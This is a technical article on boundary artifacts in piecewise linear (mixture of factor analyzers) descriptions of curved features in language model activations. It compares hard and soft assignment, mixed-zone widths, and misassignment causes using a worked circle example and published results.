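# Boundary artifacts in piecewise linear descriptions of neural network features

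## Describing curved features with flat pieces

A boundary artifact is an error that arises where two parts of a description of a neural network meet. A piecewise linear description covers a curved set of the network's internal states with flat pieces, as an atlas covers the globe with flat sheets, and each piece has its own centre and coordinates. A piece can be accurate in its middle and still fail to match its neighbour along their shared edge. Someone who mistakes this mismatch for a property of the network will report a switch or a category that the network does not have.

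### Activations, features and curves

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A feature is a variable that the network represents in these points, such as the language of the text or the country a city belongs to.

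Much interpretability research assumes that each feature has one straight direction in activation space. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate this "linear representation hypothesis" into two claims: that all representations lie along lines, and that an activation is a sum of a small number of representations. They dispute the first claim but keep the second. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most common tool for finding features, assume both. An SAE writes each activation as a sum of a few directions from one large dictionary that serves all inputs.

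The main counterexample from Engels and colleagues is the days of the week. They took SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the directions that point in similar ways, and plotted the part of each activation that a group reconstructs. In one group, the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. A single line cannot represent this arrangement, because every day has to be next to both the day before it and the day after it. The circle is also irreducible, which Engels and colleagues define to mean that no rotation or shift of the axes turns the feature into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. On a circle, the horizontal position restricts the vertical one, so the two are not independent.

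The models also compute with the circle. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

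A curved feature is a variable that the network represents along a curve or a curved surface. It is doubtful that the weekday circle is a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues themselves observed that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, although phrases like "very early on Monday" shifted the activation a little towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B and found it small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days lie 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the researchers pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that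 the ring is seven discrete states arranged in a circle. Their conclusion covers only weekdays, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

A boundary between flat pieces affects more activations when it cuts through a densely filled stretch of curve than when it runs through an empty gap, such as the one between two days. Numerical quantities are more likely to fill a curve densely. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a curved representation of a character count, which a language model uses to decide where to break a line, and traces the curvature to the combined contributions of many attention heads. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model's estimates of the mean and spread of a series of numbers lie on a curved sheet, which is not simply the sum of a separate curve for each.

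### Why a flat piece fits only nearby

From here on, the example is a circle of radius 1, cut into eight arcs of 45° so that the angles are round numbers. All values for this circle are calculated with trigonometry, not measured on a network.

Take one arc and fit a straight line to it by least squares. The line passes through the average of the arc's points, which is the centroid of the piece. Because the ends of the arc bend inwards, the centroid lies slightly inside the circle, at radius

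sin(22.5°) / (π/8) ≈ 0.974.

The line is perpendicular to the radius through the middle of the arc. The next arc is the same arc rotated by 45°, so its line is rotated by 45° too. A point's local coordinate is its distance from the centroid along the line, positive in the anticlockwise direction. It ranges from −0.383 to +0.383 between the ends of the arc.

The line fits well within its arc. It accounts for about 99% of the variance of the points, and the circle deviates from it by 0.026 in the middle of the arc and 0.051 at the ends. Extending the same line increases the error to 0.267 at the middle of the next arc and to 0.974, nearly the whole radius, at a quarter turn. The error grows because a straight line can match a curve's position and direction at a point but not its bending. At an angle θ from the point of contact, a circle has dropped away from its tangent by 1 − cos θ, or roughly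 θ²/2, so the gap grows roughly with the square of the distance.

Using smaller pieces improves accuracy inside each piece faster than it improves agreement between neighbours. With sixteen arcs instead of eight, the error at the ends of each piece falls to 0.013, a quarter of what it was. The change of direction between neighbours only halves, to 22.5°, and the number of boundaries doubles.

A circle is an easy case because it lies in a plane, so a single two-dimensional piece could hold all of it without any boundary. That piece would have one more coordinate than the circle needs, so it would also assign positions to the empty middle of the ring. The one-dimensional lines illustrate the general case, in which a feature bends outside the directions a piece covers, however many there are, as the character-count curve does. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, that curve ripples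 as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable.

### The mixture of factor analyzers

On the circle, someone chose the arcs by hand. In a language model nobody knows beforehand where the pieces should go or which way they should face. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) settles both from the data. It is a probability model that describes how an activation x could have arisen:

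1. Choose a piece k out of K pieces, with probability π_k. These probabilities are the mixture weights, and they sum to 1.
2. Draw the local coordinates z_k, a list of R numbers, from a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. R is the rank of the piece, the number of directions it has.
3. Compute the activation as x = μ_k + W_k z_k + ε.

Here μ_k is the centroid. W_k is a matrix whose R columns, called loadings, each give the change in the activation when one local coordinate rises by 1. The last term, ε, is noise that is independent across the entries of the activation, with variances on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ.

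It follows that the activations from piece k form a normal distribution around μ_k with covariance

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

The first term is the spread along the piece, and the second is the scatter in every direction. When the noise is small, the piece is shaped like a thin, flat cloud. The density of all activations is the weighted sum p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k), where N is the normal density.

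To describe a given activation, one runs the recipe backwards. Bayes' rule gives the probability that piece k produced it, its responsibility:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x | μ_j, C_j).

The logarithm of the numerator shows what counts. Up to a constant it is

log π_k − ½ log det C_k − ½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ C_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k).

The last term is a squared distance from the centroid in units of the piece's own spread. A step out of the piece increases this distance much more than an equally long step along a loading, so the best piece may not be the one with the nearest centroid. The other two terms favour pieces that are common and compact. A boundary is the set of points where the two highest responsibilities are equal, and the overlap is the zone around it in which both pieces still describe activations acceptably. The eight pieces on the circle are identical apart from rotation, so if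 they have equal weights, the boundaries fall exactly where the arcs meet, 22.5° from the middle of each arc.

The local coordinates follow from the same reasoning. Their average value, given x and given that piece k produced it, is

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k).

The factor Ψ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy entries of the activation. The identity matrix I comes from step 2, where small coordinates are more probable than large ones, and it pulls the result towards zero. Tipping and Bishop (1999) point out in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers* that, in a closely related model, this pull places μ + Wẑ closer to the centre than the perpendicular projection of the activation onto the piece. For one arc of the circle the pull is about 1%. It is stronger in directions where the piece's spread barely exceeds the noise. At a boundary, each piece's pull is towards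 its own centroid, so the pulls on the two sides act in opposite directions.

The full description of an activation is x ≈ Σ_k R_k(x) (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k). Far from any boundary, one responsibility R_k(x) is close to 1, so only its term contributes much to the sum.

### The axes inside a piece are arbitrary

The data cannot determine the individual columns of W_k. Let Q be any rotation or reflection of the R local coordinates. Then (W_k Q)(W_k Q)ᵀ = W_k Q Qᵀ W_kᵀ = W_k W_kᵀ, so replacing W_k with W_k Q leaves the covariance and the probability of every activation unchanged. The coordinates change from ẑ_k to Qᵀ ẑ_k, but the point they describe, μ_k + W_k ẑ_k, stays the same. The data do determine the subspace that the loadings span and the spread of the activations within it.

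When each piece has one direction, only the sign of that direction is arbitrary. The coordinates along two neighbouring lines on the circle may increase in opposite directions, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and both fits are equally good. When each piece has ten directions, each piece has its own 45 free angles, so the third coordinate in one piece has no special relation to the third coordinate in a neighbouring piece.

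A convention can remove most of this freedom, such as requiring the first axis to follow the greatest spread, the second the next greatest, and so on. This makes results reproducible, but it doesn't make the axes more meaningful. Interpretations of single loadings also call for caution. In one analysis, *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which applies MFA to language models, collects the 12 contexts with the highest and the 12 with the lowest value on a loading and has a language model label each set as semantic or syntactic. A rotated fit with the same likelihood could have produced different sets. Elsewhere, the paper treats the subspace as the meaningful unit and checks whether an activation's neighbours within the whole subspace share a concept. That test is more robust because rotation doesn't change the distances between points in local coordinates.

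### From digit images to language models

In *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) credit the first mixture of factor analyzers to Hinton, Dayan and Revow, who modelled images of handwritten digits and needed an approximate procedure with one optimisation nested inside another. Ghahramani and Hinton replaced it with an exact algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first computes the responsibilities and expected coordinates under the current pieces, and the second solves linear equations for better pieces. They also stressed that the method uses fewer parameters than full covariance matrices. For Llama-3.1-8B, a full covariance matrix would take about 8.4 million numbers per piece, while ten loadings take 40,960.

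Most earlier methods worked in two stages, first dividing the data into clusters and then running principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, inside each one. Tipping and Bishop gave PCA a probability model, so that a single likelihood could determine the clusters and the directions together. Unlike MFA, their model gives the noise the same variance σ² in every direction. This ties the loadings to the principal subspace of the data. It also means that rotating the whole activation space rotates the fit with it, which is not true of MFA because its noise model depends on the axes used to represent the activations. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) still uses the two-stage approach, clustering a language model's activations, treating each cluster as a local chart and giving each chart its own PCA basis.

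Shafran and colleagues describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, to apply MFA to language models. They trained 12 mixtures:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 and 18 | 8 and 22 |
| Pieces per mixture (K) | 1K, 8K, 32K | 1K, 8K, 32K |
| Rank of each piece (R) | 10 | 10 |
| Activations per mixture | 100 million | 100 million |

The layers lie about a third and two thirds of the way through each model, and the activations come from The Pile, a large public collection of text. The rank of 10 is a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping training practical. All pieces share one noise matrix Ψ. K-means, a standard clustering method, found the initial centroids in a sample of 4 million activations. Training then optimized the likelihood by gradient descent.

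The initial positions of the centroids affect where the pieces end up. With all other settings equal, the average distance between centroids after training was 108 when they started from K-means, 144 when they started at randomly chosen activations, and 72 when they started at random positions. Part of this difference is due to poor fits, since both random starts ended with worse likelihoods. But the boundaries depend on the centroids, so a boundary's position reflects the fitting procedure as well as the network.

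Boundaries matter because many concepts span more than one piece, as Shafran and colleagues found. For 670 pieces from their 8K mixtures, they asked a language model how many of the three nearest pieces had the same theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of the pieces, and all three did for 20%. One such neighbourhood covers emotions, with separate pieces for happiness and surprise. However, a shared theme doesn't establish that the pieces lie on a shared surface, because two pieces about emotions could be separate clusters with empty space between them, like the weekdays.

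Adding pieces reduces the error much less in a real model than it would if the pieces were dividing one smooth curve. On the circle, eight times as many arcs would reduce the mean squared error about 4,000-fold. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, going from 1K to 8K pieces reduced it from 5.43 to 4.68, and 32K pieces brought it to 4.48. Most of the error must come from something other than the curvature of a single feature, probably the limited rank. An activation carries many features at once, and a piece has to describe their sum with ten directions. Because the circle isolates one feature, it shows boundary errors more clearly than real activations will.

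Four kinds of error can arise at a boundary:

- **Jump:** an activation moves smoothly across the boundary, and its description changes abruptly.
- **Wrong piece:** the description assigns an activation to a neighbouring piece when it belongs to another part of the surface.
- **Incompatible coordinates:** one activation has two sets of local coordinates, such as +0.383 on one line of the circle and −0.383 on the next, and the mixture itself contains no rule for converting one into the other.
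- **Boundary-only concept:** the position of the boundary creates an apparent concept that has no counterpart in the network.

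## Choosing hard or soft assignment

An activation that moves along a curve has to change pieces somewhere, and the size of the jump depends on how the description handles the change. Hard assignment describes an activation by its single most probable piece:

x̂ = μ_k + W_k ẑ_k, where k is the piece with the highest responsibility R_k(x).

Soft assignment uses the weighted sum over all pieces, Σ_k R_k(x) (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k). It differs noticeably from hard assignment only near a boundary between pieces, where hard assignment switches from one reconstruction to the other and soft assignment passes through an equal blend of the two.

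The blend averages points in activation space. Averaging the local coordinates instead would give a meaningless result. At a boundary on the circle, for example, the two coordinates +0.383 and −0.383 average to 0, which is the coordinate of a centroid 22.5° away.

A responsibility of 50% means that a piece has an even chance of being the one that produced the activation, not that two concepts are each half present. Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) to an activation and another contributes (0, 1). An activation with both features is (1, 1), but responsibilities sum to 1, so every blend of the two contributions lies on the line between them, and the blend closest to (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tests an MFA on synthetic data of this additive kind, where each data point is a sum of points on a few circles, spheres and other shapes. The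 MFA broke the shapes apart or collapsed them. The paper's own method, which adds up a few blocks of directions, recovered 93% to 97% of the shapes' variance.

### The jump under hard assignment

If we ignore the small pull towards the centroid for now, the piece reconstructs an activation on the circle by projecting it onto the piece's line. For an activation at an angle θ from the middle of its arc, the projection preserves the position along the line, sin θ, and replaces the distance along the arc's middle radius, cos θ, with the centroid's distance, 0.974. The error is therefore parallel to the middle radius and has length |0.974 − cos θ|.

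At the boundary, this is the error of 0.051 already given for the ends of an arc (0.0506 before rounding), and it points outwards. The neighbouring piece makes an error of the same length, parallel to its own middle radius, which is 45° away. The distance between the two reconstructions is

2 × 0.0506 × sin(22.5°) ≈ 0.039.

As the activation crosses the boundary, its reconstruction jumps from 0.019 behind it to 0.019 ahead. No activation on the circle has a reconstruction in between, so a plot of the reconstructions shows eight separate strokes with gaps of about 2°, and someone could mistake the strokes for eight categories.

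For arcs of length L, the same calculation gives a jump of

2 sin(L/2) × [sin(L/2) / (L/2) − cos(L/2)] ≈ L³/12.

The jump shrinks roughly as the cube of the arc length of each piece. With sixteen pieces it is 0.005, about an eighth of its size with eight. This rate depends on the pieces dividing one smooth curve. In Gemma-2-2B, using eight times as many pieces reduced the mean squared error by only 14%, so there is no reason to expect jumps to shrink this fast there.

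### What soft assignment changes

Soft assignment removes the jump because the responsibilities change continuously, but it improves accuracy much less. At the boundary, the blend is the midpoint of the two reconstructions, so the sideways parts of their errors cancel and the outward parts remain. The midpoint lies 0.0506 × cos(22.5°) ≈ 0.047 outside the circle, compared with an error of 0.051 for either piece alone.

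An exact identity shows when blending helps. If two pieces have responsibilities R₁ and R₂, squared errors e₁² and e₂², and reconstructions a distance J apart, then

squared error of the blend = R₁e₁² + R₂e₂² − R₁R₂J².

How much soft assignment improves on the average error depends entirely on J, the jump under hard assignment. Where the jump is small compared with the error, as on the circle, soft assignment helps little. If the two errors were equal in size and at right angles, the blend would reduce the error by 29%.

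Neighbouring pieces in a language model probably resemble the circle more than the right-angled case, because both pieces miss whatever lies outside their ten directions and so share a large part of their errors. This is a guess, but it is easy to check with the mixtures Shafran and colleagues have released, by comparing J with the error for activations whose two best pieces nearly tie.

If the mixture is a correct model of the data, soft assignment also minimizes the expected squared error in reconstructing the noise-free point μ_k + W_k z_k, because the weighted sum is the mean of that point given x. This argument is weaker for curved features because a mixture of flat pieces only approximates a curve.

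### How wide the mixed zone is

How far soft assignment spreads the change depends on the noise. Suppose each piece on the circle has a noise variance of 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 0.05, which is about the size of the error at the ends of an arc. Along the line, the arc's spread adds 0.0498, for a total variance of 0.0523. Across the line, the variance is only the 0.0025 from noise.

The pieces have equal weights and equal spreads, so the log-odds between two neighbours are half the difference between their squared distances:

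log(R₁/R₂) = ½ (d₂² − d₁²).

Here d₁² and d₂² are the squared distances from the two centroids, in units of each piece's own spread. At the boundary the log-odds are 0. For an activation moving across it, they change at a rate of

sin(45°) / 0.0523 + 2 × 0.0506 × sin(22.5°) / 0.0025 ≈ 13.5 + 15.5 = 29 per radian,

or 0.51 per degree. The first term comes from the position along the lines and the second from the distance off them. A responsibility of 90% corresponds to log-odds of log 9 ≈ 2.2, so the activation reaches it about 4.3° from the boundary. The zone in which both responsibilities lie between 10% and 90% is about 8.7° wide. (The log-odds steepen slightly away from the boundary, and the exact width is 8.5°.) Eight such zones take up about a fifth of the circle.

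This much noise also strengthens the pull towards the centroids, from 1% to about 5%. Neighbouring pieces pull in opposite directions, so the jump under hard assignment grows from 0.039 to 0.073. Soft assignment then helps more, and its error at the boundary is 0.040, compared with 0.054 for one piece.

Soft assignment becomes more abrupt as noise decreases. A noise variance of 0.0005 narrows the zone to 2.7°. The description is still mathematically continuous, but nearly all of the change happens over a very short distance, so an analyst who samples activations a few degrees apart would see a jump with either hard or soft assignment.

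### Why soft assignment may be nearly hard in a language model

The two terms in the circle's log-odds come from two dimensions and are added together. More generally, if the spread of each piece is independent across dimensions, its squared distance and the logarithm of its covariance determinant are both sums with one term per dimension. Only dimensions in which two pieces differ in centre or spread contribute evidence to their log-odds, but an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so there can be thousands of contributions.

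A simple case shows how quickly the evidence accumulates. If two equally common pieces have the same spread, and their centroids differ by half a standard deviation in each of n independent dimensions, the centroids are D = 0.5√n standard deviations apart. For activations that the first piece produced, the log-odds in its favour are normally distributed with mean D²/2 and variance D². The following shares come from that distribution.

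| Dimensions in which the pieces differ | D | Activations with both responsibilities between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 34% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.8% |
| 400 | 10 | under 0.0001% |

In one dimension the two pieces are almost indistinguishable. In 400 dimensions, the same small difference per dimension makes practically every assignment certain.

A rough estimate suggests that real mixtures are near the bottom of this table. If the noise variance is about equal to the mean squared error in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, which was 4.68 per entry with 8K pieces, D reaches 5 when two centroids are about 11 apart in directions that the loadings do not cover. The average distance between centroids in the runs that Shafran and colleagues compared was between 72 and 144. Neighbouring centroids are closer than the average pair, and those runs may have used another layer or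 model, so the comparison gives an order of magnitude at best.

High responsibilities can also be overconfident. MFA treats the noise as independent across the entries of the activation, but a piece's ten directions leave out many features, each of which usually affects many entries at once. The mixture then counts the same evidence several times. Suppose the 100 dimensions in the table were really 25 independent ones, each repeated four times. The correct share of uncertain activations would be 34%, but the mixture would give 8%. A responsibility of 99.9% may therefore result more from the noise model than from how clearly an activation belongs to a piece.

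Measuring the responsibilities would show how often the choice between hard and soft assignment matters, but there seems to be no published distribution of them for a mixture fitted to a language model. The closest evidence is a figure in which Shafran and colleagues rebuild two activations step by step, adding the contributions of all pieces with nonzero responsibility in order of size. Each path has two segments, one for a centroid and one for the local offset from it. If two pieces had shared an activation evenly, its path would have had four segments. The figure is therefore consistent with nearly hard assignment, but two activations are too few to show how common that is.

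*Gaussian Mixture Attention* (2026) reports responsibilities from inside a language model, but that model has a mixture of 128 Gaussians built into its attention layers rather than fitted to its activations afterwards. On 64 validation sequences, 104 of the 128 pieces in the last layer were the most probable piece for at least one token. The entropy of overall use was 0.933, where 1 means all pieces are used equally. These numbers measure how evenly the model uses its pieces across tokens. They would be high if every token belonged entirely to one piece and the tokens were spread evenly, but also if every token were divided among all the pieces. The paper also defines an entropy per token, which is the quantity to compute for the mixtures fitted to Llama and Gemma.

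### Which rule researchers use

Shafran and colleagues use both hard and soft assignment. Their reconstruction formula is the weighted sum, which they use to measure reconstruction error. But in the appendix that reports those errors, they say SAEs usually reconstruct better because MFA "commits to a single component", which describes hard assignment. Their interpretability measure also uses one centroid and one local offset per activation.

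Their localization tests explicitly use hard assignment. These tests measure whether a method can isolate a variable that causes the model's answer, such as the continent of an entity or the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The procedure first selects the most likely piece for each activation. It then learns a mask that selects which parts of the description to use from the piece's identity and local coordinates.

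The difference between the formulas is harmless if nearly all responsibilities are close to 0 or 1, but if many are not, the reconstruction errors and the causal results refer to different descriptions of the same activations. The choice matters most for variables that depend on which piece the procedure selects. In Gemma-2-2B, using only the centroids left accuracy almost unchanged for continent (86%), language (64%) and country (59%). Knowing the piece was enough for these variables, so when an activation crosses a boundary, everything the test uses changes. On the multiple-choice task, by contrast, removing the local coordinates reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%.

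*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a method captures concepts with many instances, such as animals or countries. For MFA, the benchmark selects the one piece most associated with the concept, draws points from it and uses them to steer the language model's output. This is hard assignment of a whole concept, so the responsibilities of individual activations don't affect it. If the concept spans several pieces, as emotions do in the mixtures of Shafran and colleagues, the benchmark tests only one part of it. A low coverage score could then reflect the selection of a single piece rather than the quality of the mixture as a whole.

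The assignment rule also matters during fitting. K-means assigns each activation entirely to one cluster, whereas likelihood training lets an activation influence several pieces in proportion to their responsibilities. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, argue that K-means consistently finds densities with less overlap than the soft method. A narrow overlap between pieces fitted with hard assignment may therefore partly reflect the fitting method. Shafran and colleagues used K-means only to set the starting centroids of their mixtures, so the overlap could grow during training.

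### Temperature and keeping only the top few pieces

A temperature T can set the assignment anywhere between hard and fully even. Dividing all log-odds by T makes the new responsibilities proportional to R_k(x)^(1/T). At T = 1, they equal the mixture's original responsibilities. The assignment becomes hard as T approaches 0 and more even as T rises above 1.

On the circle with noise variance 0.0025, T = 2 widens the mixed zone from 8.5° to 16°. It doesn't improve the reconstruction at the boundary, where the two pieces tie at any temperature and the blend stays 0.047 outside the circle. Further inside a piece it makes the reconstruction worse, because the blend now includes a neighbour's line that has moved away from the curve. At 8° from the boundary, the best piece alone has an error of 0.006. At T = 2, the neighbour's 10% share raises the error to 0.016. (These errors again leave out the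 pull towards the centroid.)

A temperature above 1 is easier to justify as a correction for overconfidence. In the example with 25 independent dimensions repeated four times, T = 4 restores the correct responsibilities exactly. Real activations don't repeat this simply, so an analyst must estimate T from held-out data. One way is to refit the mixture and check whether pairs of activations that share a piece with 90% confidence still share one about as often as those probabilities imply.

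Soft assignment is also unwieldy. With 8,000 pieces of rank 10, the full description of one activation has 88,000 entries. Keeping only the m largest responsibilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 reduces this to 11 numbers for each piece kept, plus the identities of those pieces.

Keeping only the m pieces with the highest responsibilities, and rescaling those to sum to one, introduces new boundaries where the last piece kept changes. The jump there is approximately that piece's rescaled responsibility times the distance between the reconstructions of the two pieces that swap. On the circle, keeping two pieces is safe because the second-best piece changes in the middle of an arc, where its responsibility is less than one in a hundred million. On a curved surface, two are not enough because three pieces can meet at a corner. If their responsibilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, the second piece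 gets 43% after rescaling, so swapping it for the third causes a jump of 43% of the distance between their reconstructions. In general, d + 1 pieces meet at the corners of a d-dimensional surface, so m should be at least d + 1 to keep the description continuous.

Keeping the top few responsibilities and rescaling them still produces an average. One of Fel and colleagues' methods instead adds together the k blocks of directions with the largest contributions, which suits features that are present at the same time.

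### Comparing assignment scores on images

Responsibilities are one way to score how well a piece suits a data point. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues, 2026) compares five scores in a model that covers image data with curved pieces. Each piece has an encoder, which converts an image into local coordinates with an estimate of their uncertainty, and a decoder, which converts the coordinates back into an image. All five scores go through the same formula with a temperature, so the paper compares kinds of soft assignment but doesn't test soft assignment against hard.

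The first score is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a limit below which the log-probability of the image under that piece cannot lie. It depends on how well the piece reconstructs the image. The other four use only the encoder and favour the piece whose local coordinates lie closest to the centre of its range. They differ in how they treat uncertainty:

- The position score ignores it.
- The sampled score draws one random position from the encoder's estimate.
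- The averaged score takes the mean log-density over all such positions.
- The overlap score, called prior-marginal routing in the paper, measures how much the encoder's estimate overlaps with the piece's expected range.

The researchers trained ten pieces on each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA). They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and averaged it over three runs. A lower distance is better.

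| Dataset | ELBO | Position | Sampled | Averaged | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.80 | 12.99 | 13.79 | 12.77 | 12.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 43.64 | 38.42 | 39.77 | 38.03 | 38.53 |
| CelebA | 47.14 | 43.46 | 44.05 | 43.89 | 43.69 |

The ELBO score was best on digits and clearly worst on clothing and faces. Coomans and colleagues say its weakness is a feedback loop in which a piece that reconstructs poorly at first receives little weight, so it learns little from the data and becomes even worse relative to the other pieces. The position, averaged and overlap scores mostly differ by no more than the variation between runs. Coomans and colleagues chose the overlap score as their default for its robustness.

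MFA responsibilities correspond to the ELBO score at T = 1, because in a linear Gaussian model the bound equals the log-probability. The result on clothing and faces does not justify replacing them with an encoder-only score. On the circle, an activation in the middle of one arc has local coordinate 0 both in its own piece and in the piece on the opposite side, because projection onto a line discards the distance to that line. A score based only on local coordinates would be the same for both pieces and could assign the activation to the wrong one. Coomans and colleagues can avoid this because they train nonlinear encoders together with the assignment.

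They used a temperature of 1 for digits and clothing. During training, they lowered it from 6 to 2 for faces and from 1 to 0.2 for a synthetic surface shaped like a doughnut with two holes. They also penalized using the pieces unevenly over a whole batch of images. Since the penalty applied only to the batch average, single images could still belong almost entirely to one piece. To generate an image, they picked one piece at random and ran only its decoder.

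### Matching the rule to the purpose

Soft assignment at T = 1 is the better default for reconstructing activations, especially for reconstructions that will go back into the network. It is continuous, and on the circle it is slightly more accurate at the boundaries. It also suits experiments that move an activation gradually along a curve, where a jump in the reconstruction could look like a sudden response of the network. For short paths, an alternative is to use one piece throughout and stop when its error becomes too large.

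Hard assignment is better for reading local coordinates, labelling pieces and collecting examples, since each needs a single coordinate system. The analyst should also record the second-best piece and its responsibility, and check whether the conclusion holds without activations whose top responsibility is below 90%. Repeating the check at a higher temperature is useful because responsibilities can be overconfident. Generating a new activation also requires choosing one piece at random, according to the mixture weights, and sampling from it, because averaging draws from several pieces would put points in the empty space between them.

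Causal tests must use the same assignment rule on the input that supplies the activation and the input that receives it. Otherwise, part of the measured effect comes from the change of rule.

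## Finding activations assigned to the wrong piece

Hard assignment places each activation in one piece, and that piece can be wrong in several senses. In a simulation, the stretch of the curve that each point came from is known, so an assignment is wrong if it picks a different stretch. An assignment can also be unstable, meaning that a second fit to the same data groups the activation with different neighbours. Finally, an assignment can conflict with the network's behaviour, meaning that putting the chosen piece's reconstruction back into the network changes the output more than another piece's reconstruction would.

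In a language model, an analyst can test only for instability and for disagreement with the network. The model computes with activations and has no pieces of its own, so there is no true piece to compare with the assigned one. Simulations still help because they show what causes errors and how large they are.

### Why activations end up in the wrong piece

Noise can move an activation across a boundary. With a noise variance of 0.0025, one standard deviation of noise moves an activation 2.9° along the circle. About 5% of activations land in the arc next to the one they came from, and 98% of these started within 5.7° of a boundary.

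No assignment rule can eliminate these errors. If two pieces are equally common and have the same spread, with centroids D standard deviations apart, the best rule misassigns 11% of activations at D = 2.5 and 0.6% at D = 5. Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Clustering in Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Models*, prove a similar lower bound on the error for any number of clusters. When all clusters have the same covariance, the smallest achievable error falls roughly as exp(−D²/8), where D is the distance between the two closest centres in units of the clusters' spread.

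Unequal mixture weights move the boundary itself. Suppose one piece on the circle has four times its neighbour's weight and all else is equal. This adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds in its favour. Near the boundary the log-odds change by 0.51 per degree, so the point where the two pieces tie moves

1.39 / 0.51 ≈ 2.7°

into the neighbour's arc. At the new boundary, the heavier piece's line misses the circle by 0.070 and the neighbour's line by only 0.034. Throughout the 2.7° strip, hard assignment picks the piece that reconstructs the activation worse. The strip narrows as the noise decreases, to 0.9° for a variance of 0.0005.

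If the weights match how common the pieces are, this shift reduces total errors. In the two-piece example with D = 2.5, when one piece is four times as common as the other, it reduces the overall error from 11% to 7.7%. But the rarer piece loses 24% of its activations instead of 11%, which matters to someone studying a rare concept next to a common one.

The log-determinant term lowers the log-odds of broad pieces, because they spread the same probability over a larger volume. Suppose a narrow piece and a broad piece share a centre, and the broad one has twice the standard deviation in each of ten directions. The term lowers the broad piece's log-odds by 10 log 2 ≈ 6.9, which has the same effect as making the narrow piece 1,024 times as common. Activations are therefore assigned to the broad piece only if they are far from the shared centre. With equal weights, 8.5% of the activations that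 the broad piece produced are assigned to the narrow piece, and 4.7% of those that the narrow piece produced are assigned to the broad one. Mixtures of language model activations contain both types of piece. Shafran and colleagues describe a broad piece that covers film genres and a narrow one centred on the token "National".

Sharing one noise matrix among all pieces misplaces boundaries when some regions are more scattered than others. For example, suppose two equally common clusters have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and their centres are 6 units apart in a direction that no loading covers. With a shared variance, the boundary lies halfway between the centres, and 6.7% of the wider cluster falls on the wrong side. Separate variances would move the boundary towards the tighter cluster, reducing the wider cluster's error to 3.0% but raising the tighter cluster's from 0.1% to 1.3%.

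A fixed rank causes errors where a region varies in more directions than its piece has. Suppose a piece has ten directions, but its region also varies in an eleventh, with nine times the noise variance. The piece models this extra variation as noise and so gives it a low probability. If an otherwise equal neighbour has a loading in the eleventh direction, the neighbour gains 2.9 in log-odds on average, a factor of 18. Shafran and colleagues used one rank for simplicity, as a conservative estimate of how many directions a region needs. The right number seems to vary. In their localization tests, variables such as continent needed a much lower rank than the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

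### How much depends on the starting point

The terms above determine assignments once the pieces are in place, but poor initialization can misplace the pieces. *Clustering Stability* (2010) explains that when K-means is run on well-separated clusters, centroids move within clusters but not between them, so the result depends on how many initial centroids fall into each cluster.

K-subspaces, a method similar to MFA but with hard assignment, can put most points in the wrong cluster. It alternates between assigning each point to the nearest flat subspace and refitting each subspace with PCA. *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* (Lipor, Hong and colleagues, 2017) tests it on 400 points from four three-dimensional subspaces in a 100-dimensional space. With one random start, 61% of the points were in the wrong cluster. The data had no noise, so the error came entirely from the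 random start and from stopping after a few iterations. The paper then counts how often each pair of points shared a cluster across several runs and clusters the points by these counts. This reduced the error to 25% with 5 runs and to zero with 50.

Proofs that such methods succeed also assume good initialization. Chen and Zhang show that a hard-assignment algorithm reaches their error floor within about log n iterations for n data points if the initial assignment is decent. *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering* (2022) proves that K-subspaces finds the correct clusters when it starts from a particular initialization procedure and the subspaces are not too closely aligned.

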